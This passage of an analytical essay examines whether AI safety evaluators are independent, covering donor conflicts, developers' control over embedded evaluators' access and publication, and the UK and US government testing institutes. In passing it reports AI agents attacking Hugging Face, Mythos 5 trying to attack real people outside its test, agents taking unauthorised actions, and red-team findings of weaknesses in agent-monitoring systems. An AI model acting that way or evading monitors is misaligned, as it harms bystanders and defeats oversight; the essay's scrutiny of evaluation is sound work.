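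It is less clear whether this would concentrate the market. Extra funding would help the richer developer pull ahead, but the fees would leave it with less to spend on improving its models, and disappointed customers could switch to a rival. Dave and colleagues ran the comparison with all the players following fixed rules, and again with language models making the decisions of the developers, the regulator and the funders. Paid submissions increased market concentration in one version and reduced it in the other.

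Both versions used the same scoring rules, so the disagreement must come from how the players planned or from chance. Dave and colleagues ran too few simulations to establish either result. For each condition in their main study, on whether benchmarks should keep their questions private, they ran 50 simulations with fixed rules and 10 with language models. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict real markets. Developers cannot enter or leave the simulated market, so it could not show paid rankings keeping newcomers out. It also models how consumers use leaderboards, which are quite different from METR's written judgements about catastrophic risk.

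### Donors and staff with stakes in developers

An evaluator can refuse all payment from a developer and still rely on funding from people who own part of that developer. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, asked developers in an open letter to use embedded evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) replied that many of the forum's members might not qualify.

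Bak-Coleman traced links between AI companies, evaluators and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund these charities, which help create evaluators, and staff move between all three. Page Hedley, for example, worked at OpenAI and then at Longview Philanthropy, which runs a fund that supports METR, before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

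Some of Anthropic's early investors have ties to organizations that support METR. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which also supports METR, and has invested in Goodfire. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have provided most of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes.

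Bak-Coleman thinks that routing an investor's money to an evaluator through a charity does not remove the conflict of interest. He asks how people would react if shareholders in BP and Shell funded a charity that funded the inspectors of oil companies. He expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He replies that the structure and how it looks to the public are the problem, whatever each person intends. Even after shares move into a charity, evaluators may still benefit if the developer prospers, because the charity then has more to give away.

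METR judges a staff member's conflicts of interest by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the evaluators' network of donors. An evaluator can take an employee with a conflict off a project, but that doesn't work when the conflict comes from a donor who helps pay everyone's salary.

METR has tightened its rules on donations. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes once described it as open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, or made at their direction. The ban, as worded on METR's funding page, does not cover outside investors, the group that worries Bak-Coleman.

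Family ties have also drawn criticism. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that people who have worked for developers are well suited to evaluating their models. They are probably right about the expertise, which is a reason to tolerate the conflict of interest and disclose it, but the conflict may still affect the evaluations.

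Bak-Coleman's evidence shows the appearance of a conflict of interest, but he does not identify a finding that an evaluator softened to protect a donor's investment. He also used AI extensively to compile his map of connections, and he invites readers to report mistakes. His comparison with oil companies is imperfect because many of these donors fund evaluators because they believe AI could be catastrophic. Such donors might push an evaluator to exaggerate danger instead of hiding it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which evaluators can manage by disclosing them or by taking people off a project.

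These two biases would not necessarily cancel out. An investor might want to hear that a developer manages its risks well, while a donor who fears catastrophe might want to hear that its models are alarmingly powerful. A report that overstated a model's abilities and praised the developer's safeguards could please both.

METR's published work offers some evidence against a bias towards developers. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI with similar results. A developer may welcome such findings, because it can fix the weaknesses and take credit for inviting the test. METR's rejection of Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk is stronger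 evidence, because it contradicted the company on a central safety claim even though several of METR's supporters had connections to Anthropic's early investors.

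## How developers control what evaluators may see and publish

No matter who funds an evaluator, the developer's terms of access determine which questions it can investigate, which records and staff it can reach, and what it can tell the public. Until recently, outsiders usually tested only a finished model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, but on terms that leave the developers considerable control.

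### The promises of September 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 increased pressure for closer inspection. Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo concluded that meaningful outside testing required embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry on September 12 to slow the progress of AI models and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI said outside groups would be able to assess its models during training, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups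 test its models during training*, pointed out that the company had not named any partners or set terms of access.

At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed their pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, at the White House. The one-page accord lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. President Trump, who also signed it, called it "morally binding". The accord does not specify how evaluators should carry out their reviews, so a company could keep its promise of independent evaluation with a narrow review on its own terms. When OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluations in November, it said they supported commitments including the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

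Amodei said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two anonymous sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic responded that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. By October 8, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

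The companies' main worry was that embedded staff might take trade secrets to rivals. This is a reasonable concern, but the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence about risk. For example, to explain why a training method might reward a model for deceiving people, an evaluator may have to describe the method in enough detail to help a competitor. Developers may also be cautious because of legal risk. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and an evaluator's report on similar incidents could help the state's lawyers.

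### Choosing the evaluator and the question

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research shows how a developer can influence an evaluation from the start. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. The two organizations had already worked together on training methods meant to stop models from pursuing hidden aims. Earlier collaboration can help an evaluator start work faster, but it also lets the developer judge how accommodating the evaluator is likely to be.

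A developer may also help decide who evaluates it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement under which each embedded staff member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but if a developer used security as a pretext for rejecting a persistent critic, outsiders would find it hard to prove.

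Apollo will judge whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims: that training did not encourage such behavior, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A developer can improve its chances of a clean result by giving evaluators fewer records, even if it does not hide any particular one, because showing that something has not happened takes a lot of evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tries to get round its safeguards in one of every 1,000 internal sessions, and that evaluators recognise every attempt in the sessions they read. If they can read 500 sessions chosen at random, they have about a 61 percent chance (0.999<sup>500</sup>) of finding no attempts. With 5,000 sessions, the chance is less than 1 percent.

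Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed in early December over the scope of Apollo's assignment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating it as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Records of a training run could help Apollo assess claims about training, but they would reveal much less about what models do during internal use.

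Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. OpenAI had announced Apollo's work in two stages, so part of the disagreement may be about what Apollo gets now and what it will get later.

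Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, consider the access too limited and think Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Only seven weeks before accepting them, it had argued that meaningful testing required the same access as employees. Refusing the terms would have been more consistent with that position, but Apollo would then have seen none of the training records.

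### Access to records and staff

OpenAI agreed to give Apollo relevant code, data and results from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Apollo can also question intermediate versions of the models. However, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI promised not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo may have trouble checking whether OpenAI keeps this promise, since it cannot easily judge the security risk of a document it has never seen.

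Evaluators may not know that data is missing. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. The delay may have been an innocent mistake, but if the investigators had kept to their original two-day plan, they might have written their report without those transcripts.

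Staff can help evaluators find such gaps. When METR reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's risk report in 2025, its evidence included interviews with key employees as well as internal documents and written answers (METR). At OpenAI, Apollo can discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest people to authorise. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

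Apollo also needs a formal attestation from OpenAI before it can publish what it learned from an employee, unless it can establish the same fact independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule helps readers in some ways, because employees can be mistaken and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But an employee who wants to report that a manager skipped a safety check may not want the company to know about the conversation.

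OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety.

One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled the week of the departure differently, as one of arguments over evaluators' access. Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements and asked colleagues why they had to, when Altman had already promised employee-like access. By Balesni's account, nobody had a good answer. This does not show that the question led to the dismissal, and OpenAI's stated reason may be accurate. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing what the three shared and what they were allowed to share.

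All three said that the November agreements made it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted. They have an obvious grievance against their former employer, but they also know its internal systems better than most critics do. Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators, even when OpenAI has authorised those employees to talk.

### From draft to publication

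Developers usually see a report before the public does. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. Such editing can make a report more accurate, but changes in emphasis also affect what readers remember. A serious finding may get much less attention on page 40 than in the first paragraph, even if the wording is identical.

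After commenting on the draft, the developer can use its contractual right to redact information from the published report. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A reader might therefore learn that Apollo considers a safeguard weak without learning why. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's October assessment show that even an evaluator with much better access can be left publishing conclusions without all the evidence behind them. Readers who cannot inspect the evidence have to rely more on the evaluator's independence.

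OpenAI had much more control over publication in an earlier pilot, in which METR and Redwood tested its system for monitoring AI agents. They found weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact the summary and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its safeguards in live use, but they had not verified this.

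There are good reasons not to publish instructions for evading a monitor. UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* reports that the evaluators also said the pilot was never intended to make the system fully transparent to the public. Still, the pilot's terms were stricter than the standard practice OpenAI later described, which allowed evaluators to disclose whether OpenAI had made major redactions.

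Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about any such model. The public therefore won't see some of the evidence that makes embedded evaluation valuable, since Apollo and others argue that some of the most serious risks arise inside companies before release. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could be what Bovens calls a forum, which judges OpenAI and imposes consequences, but the public would have little way of knowing if it ignored a warning.

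Developers can also affect when a report appears. Under the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can request publication delays. A short delay might give it time to fix a vulnerability before attackers read about it, but a longer one could hold back an unfavourable report until after a product launch, when it would be less useful to customers and regulators.

### The next invitation

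Evaluators are often negotiating their next project with the developer while they write the report on the current one. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, but have not finalised the details. METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed to a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, subject to agreement on its scope. The evaluators know that more access is at stake, although neither arrangement formally depends on a favourable report.

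Anthropic offers outside evaluators three levels of access, with the prospect of moving up. At the first level, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio is at the first level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

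Testing a new partner's competence and security before showing it more secrets makes sense. But an evaluator at the first level has the weakest right to publish criticism and the most to gain by pleasing Anthropic. Anthropic could reduce this problem by promising to base promotion on security and technical quality, and by letting someone else judge whether an evaluator qualifies.

Developers and evaluators have also discussed barring individual evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make leaks less likely. If the rule applied to whole organisations, however, an evaluator in a dispute with one developer would have no current work with another to fall back on. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has not had to accept an organisation-wide rule.

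### The terms compared

The most important differences between the agreements are who can talk to staff and who decides what the public reads. All the agreements in the table date from 2026.

| Agreement | Duration | Access | Staff interviews | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood (July–August) | Three weeks | Internal code and documents, with an escort on site | Some technical staff | Broad summary only | Sensitive information; evaluators cannot disclose the cuts |
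| Anthropic, first level (October) | Unclear | Material for a narrow investigation | Unclear | Needs Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can refuse approval |
| Anthropic, second level (October) | Unclear | More information than the first level | Unclear | No approval needed | Evaluators can challenge cuts publicly |
| Anthropic with six METR staff, third level (October) | Unclear | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices | Narrow categories; METR can challenge cuts publicly |
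| OpenAI with Apollo (November) | Four months | Agreed models, periods and training records | Staff authorised by OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |
| OpenAI with METR (November) | Unclear | Records and intermediate models from one large training run | Unclear | METR's own findings | Confidential information |
| OpenAI with Transluce (November) | Six weeks | Several models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Staff approved by OpenAI | Results on released models only | Non-public information; Transluce can say if cuts affected its conclusions |
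| OpenAI with Goodfire (November) | Unclear | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Confidential information |

METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest. The six METR staff it covers have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to treat them like colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. It worries that evaluators who also work with other companies might leak the architecture, though Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

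Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose its examiners or dismiss them when an agreement expires. Anthropic chose METR, and although their agreement gives METR strong rights while it lasts, Anthropic could decline to renew it.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, who objected that the evaluations were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four would have access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues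 and couldn't use Slack would struggle to do an ordinary job, let alone look for problems that nobody had mentioned.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each evaluator and for having the final say on much of what they could investigate. Different tasks may justify different access, but the variation makes the results harder to compare. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed in October.

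As thezvi notes, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could find that a model behaved well in the selected tests without discovering that the company had ignored its own rules for deciding when to release it.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an independent audit. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs, fix unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The newsletter thezvi compares this to contract work. It also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal suggests some determination to stay independent, but Goodfire's work for OpenAI is still not an outside check on the company.

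OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance for frontier models, said the company was providing deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

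No law required OpenAI to admit the evaluators, and access to training records and unreleased models could reveal problems that tests of a finished model would miss. These are good reasons not to dismiss the evaluations as worthless, but they do not show that OpenAI has provided employee-like access. Transluce, which will work under one of the agreements, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI could have described November's agreements as a first step towards Altman's promise and said when it expected to fulfil the rest.

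### Whether fear of losing access softens findings

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Two comparisons could show whether this changes their reports, but nobody has made either for AI. Ideally, researchers would compare evaluators' private conclusions with what they published. They could also check whether evaluators that depend on a developer reach milder conclusions than independent teams with the same evidence, much as the researchers in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings.

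METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, with an appendix explaining the differences (METR). It did the same for a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR (2026)). METR wrote the later versions to take account of changes Anthropic was making to its own reports, so they are better evidence of how METR responds to new information than of how it responds to pressure.

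The best direct evidence of pressure comes from evaluators themselves. METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting them or any other outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings, so their admission is evidence that fear can affect how evaluators write a report, but not that it reversed a conclusion. METR made a similar admission about its need for good working relationships in its pilot with four developers.

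Critical reports show that evaluators sometimes speak out despite these worries, but not how often they stay quiet. Suppose the public sees 30 reports of serious problems from 100 evaluations. Evaluators might have found problems in 30 cases and reported them all, or found problems in 40 and left out ten. The published reports could look the same either way.

METR's experience after criticising developers is more informative. In October 2026, five months after METR rejected Anthropic's argument about catastrophic risk, Anthropic gave it the best access of any evaluator in the table. OpenAI also signed a new agreement with METR after the critical reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face attack. If developers routinely punished criticism by withdrawing access, METR should have been among the first to lose it.

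However, METR may be an unusual case because it is the best-known evaluator, and both companies wanted to reassure the public after the Hugging Face attack. Dropping METR then would have looked terrible. A smaller evaluator might have less protection, particularly if its finding threatened to delay an important release. METR's criticism in May, by contrast, concerned the risks of a model that Anthropic had already released.

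Declared redactions are another kind of evidence. For its review of the February risk report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, as well as a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). METR tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence, so readers could see which ones they had to take on trust. But redactions don't show what an evaluator chose not to write.

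The dispute between Apollo and OpenAI shows that an evaluator can complain while its work is still under way, but that doing so may be risky. Chen said he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. If OpenAI later gave Apollo less access, outsiders might struggle to tell whether it was responding to the complaint, protecting trade secrets or changing its research plans.

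Transluce has promised to publish what additional access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This may make some of OpenAI's control over the evaluation easier to see, but the report will leave out any requests Transluce didn't make because it expected OpenAI to refuse.

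## Government safety institutes that cannot demand access

A tax-funded safety institute doesn't need fees from developers or grants from their investors, but it may still have to ask developers for access to their models, as a private evaluator does. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body of its kind, yet in September 2026 Anthropic released one of its most capable models without letting the institute test it.

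### What the UK's money buys

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It now has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, that budget would pay for more than 100 limited audits a year.

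Public money has also eased the shortage of experts. Farrell (2026) reports in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the institute can offer technical experts double the usual civil service salary, because the government counts the cost as research spending. It can also hire faster than most of the civil service, though AI companies still pay more.

The institute still has no legal power to compel a company to share a model for testing. Changing that would require legislation, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but a speaker in the House of Lords complained in January 2026 that it had stalled, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes parliamentary records.

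In August Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider a law if voluntary agreements no longer protected the public. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety Tests* also reports his claim that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

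### The loss of access in 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners on September 1. The Financial Times then reported that the UK institute had not tested it before release, although comparable US organisations had. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

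The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. According to the letter, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. De Zoete added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

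On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes the Politico report to a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

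The Telegraph reported in October that the US had reversed its position (cited in Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). On October 12, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Some of this sequence is much better established than the rest:

| Claim | On the record | Other reports |
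|---|---|---|
| The institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | The director's letter to Parliament | The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter |
| The White House asked two companies to hold back models | Nobody | A US official, a British official and one other person, all unnamed |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Nobody | Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied |
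| OpenAI withheld a model | Nobody | Nothing definite |
| The White House reversed its policy | Narayan said talks had secured access | The Telegraph |
| The institute is testing Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan | None needed |

Anthropic said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to expand access to more domestic and international partners, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. This suggests that the government had some say over who received the model, but it does not show whether officials had told Anthropic to exclude the institute.

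When the US official said that reviewing models first was the policy for every new frontier model, this may have referred to the order of testing. GPT-6 Astra could fit that policy, because American officials may have seen it before the British did. Sam Altman was already describing the US review of Astra as productive on September 2, shortly before its release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that a US executive order in June had already provided for a voluntary government preview before any other trusted partner received a model.

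Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute was without Mythos 5.1 earlier than that, by September 1 at the latest, and may have been without it for longer. Narayan did not say that the institute now had Mythos 5.1. The only model he named came from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. The Indian Express points out that ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

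### Several developers but one government

Working with several developers protects the UK institute less than it seems to, because the US government can influence all the American ones at once. A request from the White House could lead OpenAI and Anthropic to act in effect as a single supplier, even though they compete.

The request may have been voluntary, but Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously, since in June the US had imposed export restrictions that cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models. Good relations with Anthropic might therefore not have been enough for the institute, because Anthropic also had to consider the White House.

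Britain got its access back through diplomacy. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping ministers and technology executives to talk. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models.

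Relying on diplomacy may make ministers more cautious in public. The government did not criticise Anthropic directly over Mythos 5.1, and officials played down the effect of the reported White House request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. That may have been sensible if they were negotiating in private, but it meant the public learned about the problem mainly from unnamed sources.

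The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights. He argued that an institute relying on developers to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could, for example, make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. This would help if a developer merely found testing inconvenient. It might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering that model only to American organisations. And if US law prohibited what British law required, a company with most of its staff and business in the US would probably follow US law.

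Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on the UK's AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious". Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more hopeful, and suggest that the security institute do more work that does not need early access to models, such as helping British testing firms. Other governments' institutes already use Inspect, its free software for evaluating models.

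This would make the institute's work less dependent on access. But the public would still need someone to test the most capable models before release, and better software cannot replace access to a model that nobody outside the US may use.

### Whether dependence has softened the findings

The loss of access shows that the institute is vulnerable, but not that its findings are wrong or that it softened them to please anyone.

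The Next Web describes the institute as one of the most direct critics of how AI agents behave. In August the institute's testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute the next month, but the evidence that it did so as a punishment is poor. Anthropic said it had given the model only to US organisations, and the EU's cybersecurity agency did not have it either.

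The institute also published criticism soon after the October announcement. On October 23, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test, and that it often gave invalid reasons for believing such people were simulated. The paper reported similar results in other companies' models. The institute had already written publicly about Mythos 5's unsanctioned behaviour, so saying nothing more might have looked odd, but an institute worried about losing its newly restored access could still have found reasons to delay.

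The institute was even blunter in a late November letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, which said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Developers would probably have preferred a more reassuring message. But Burnham wanted an international agreement on AI and cited the letter in support, so the letter is better evidence that the institute is independent of developers than that it is independent of ministers.

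Outsiders cannot work out how often the institute holds back a finding, because they do not know everything it tests. In March 2026 an MP or peer asked what the government knew about the institute's assessment of xAI's model Grok. Narayan answered that, for commercial and security reasons, the government does not give a running commentary on which models it has access to (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He had used the same wording in January, when asked about access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

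Secrecy about an unreleased product can be reasonable, but it becomes harder to justify once the product is on sale. It also fits poorly with the government's founding statement, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which gave "publicly accountable evaluations" as part of the reason for creating the institute.

Parliament can question the institute, though not always quickly. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter dated September 7, Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members would be away. Still, a letter to Byrne put the institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 on the record. A private evaluator in the same position would not have had to answer to a parliamentary committee.

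### Company money in the Alignment Project

The institute accepts some money from developers, though not to pay for its model tests. Its Alignment Project gives grants to outside alignment researchers. In February 2026 OpenAI promised the project about £5.6 million, about a fifth of the new total of about £27 million. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business have also supported the project.

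The institute leads the selection of grants. OpenAI said its contribution would pay for more of the projects that had passed the existing review, and would not influence how the fund chose them. This is a useful safeguard, because a company that could choose the projects might favour research that suited its own products. It does less to stop the people running the fund from avoiding topics that might discourage a company from giving again.

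OpenAI gets much less power over the institute from its £5.6 million contribution than from its control of its models. Without that money, the fund would still have more than £21 million and the institute would still have its own budget.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri have a different reason for advising the institute against becoming a research funder. They worry that it would overstretch the technical staff, who are the institute's most important asset.

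### Political control of the US centre

The main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had more trouble with politicians than with developers. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. It is part of the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

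Like the UK institute, the centre tests models by agreement. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson said its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which began in 2024, were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The following month, Trump administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who also said the White House had ordered the centre to remove its announcement of the May agreements. The centre continued to test models, but privately.

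OpenAI, on the other side of this argument, had told officials that the centre was important and that they should preserve its power. The company may have had selfish reasons, since a civilian agency it already knew might delay its releases less than national-security officials would. But its position makes it hard to explain the end of public reports as a favour to the industry, or as regulatory capture under Carpenter and Moss's standard.

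The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April, days after a former Anthropic researcher started as director, the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. His replacement left after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since.

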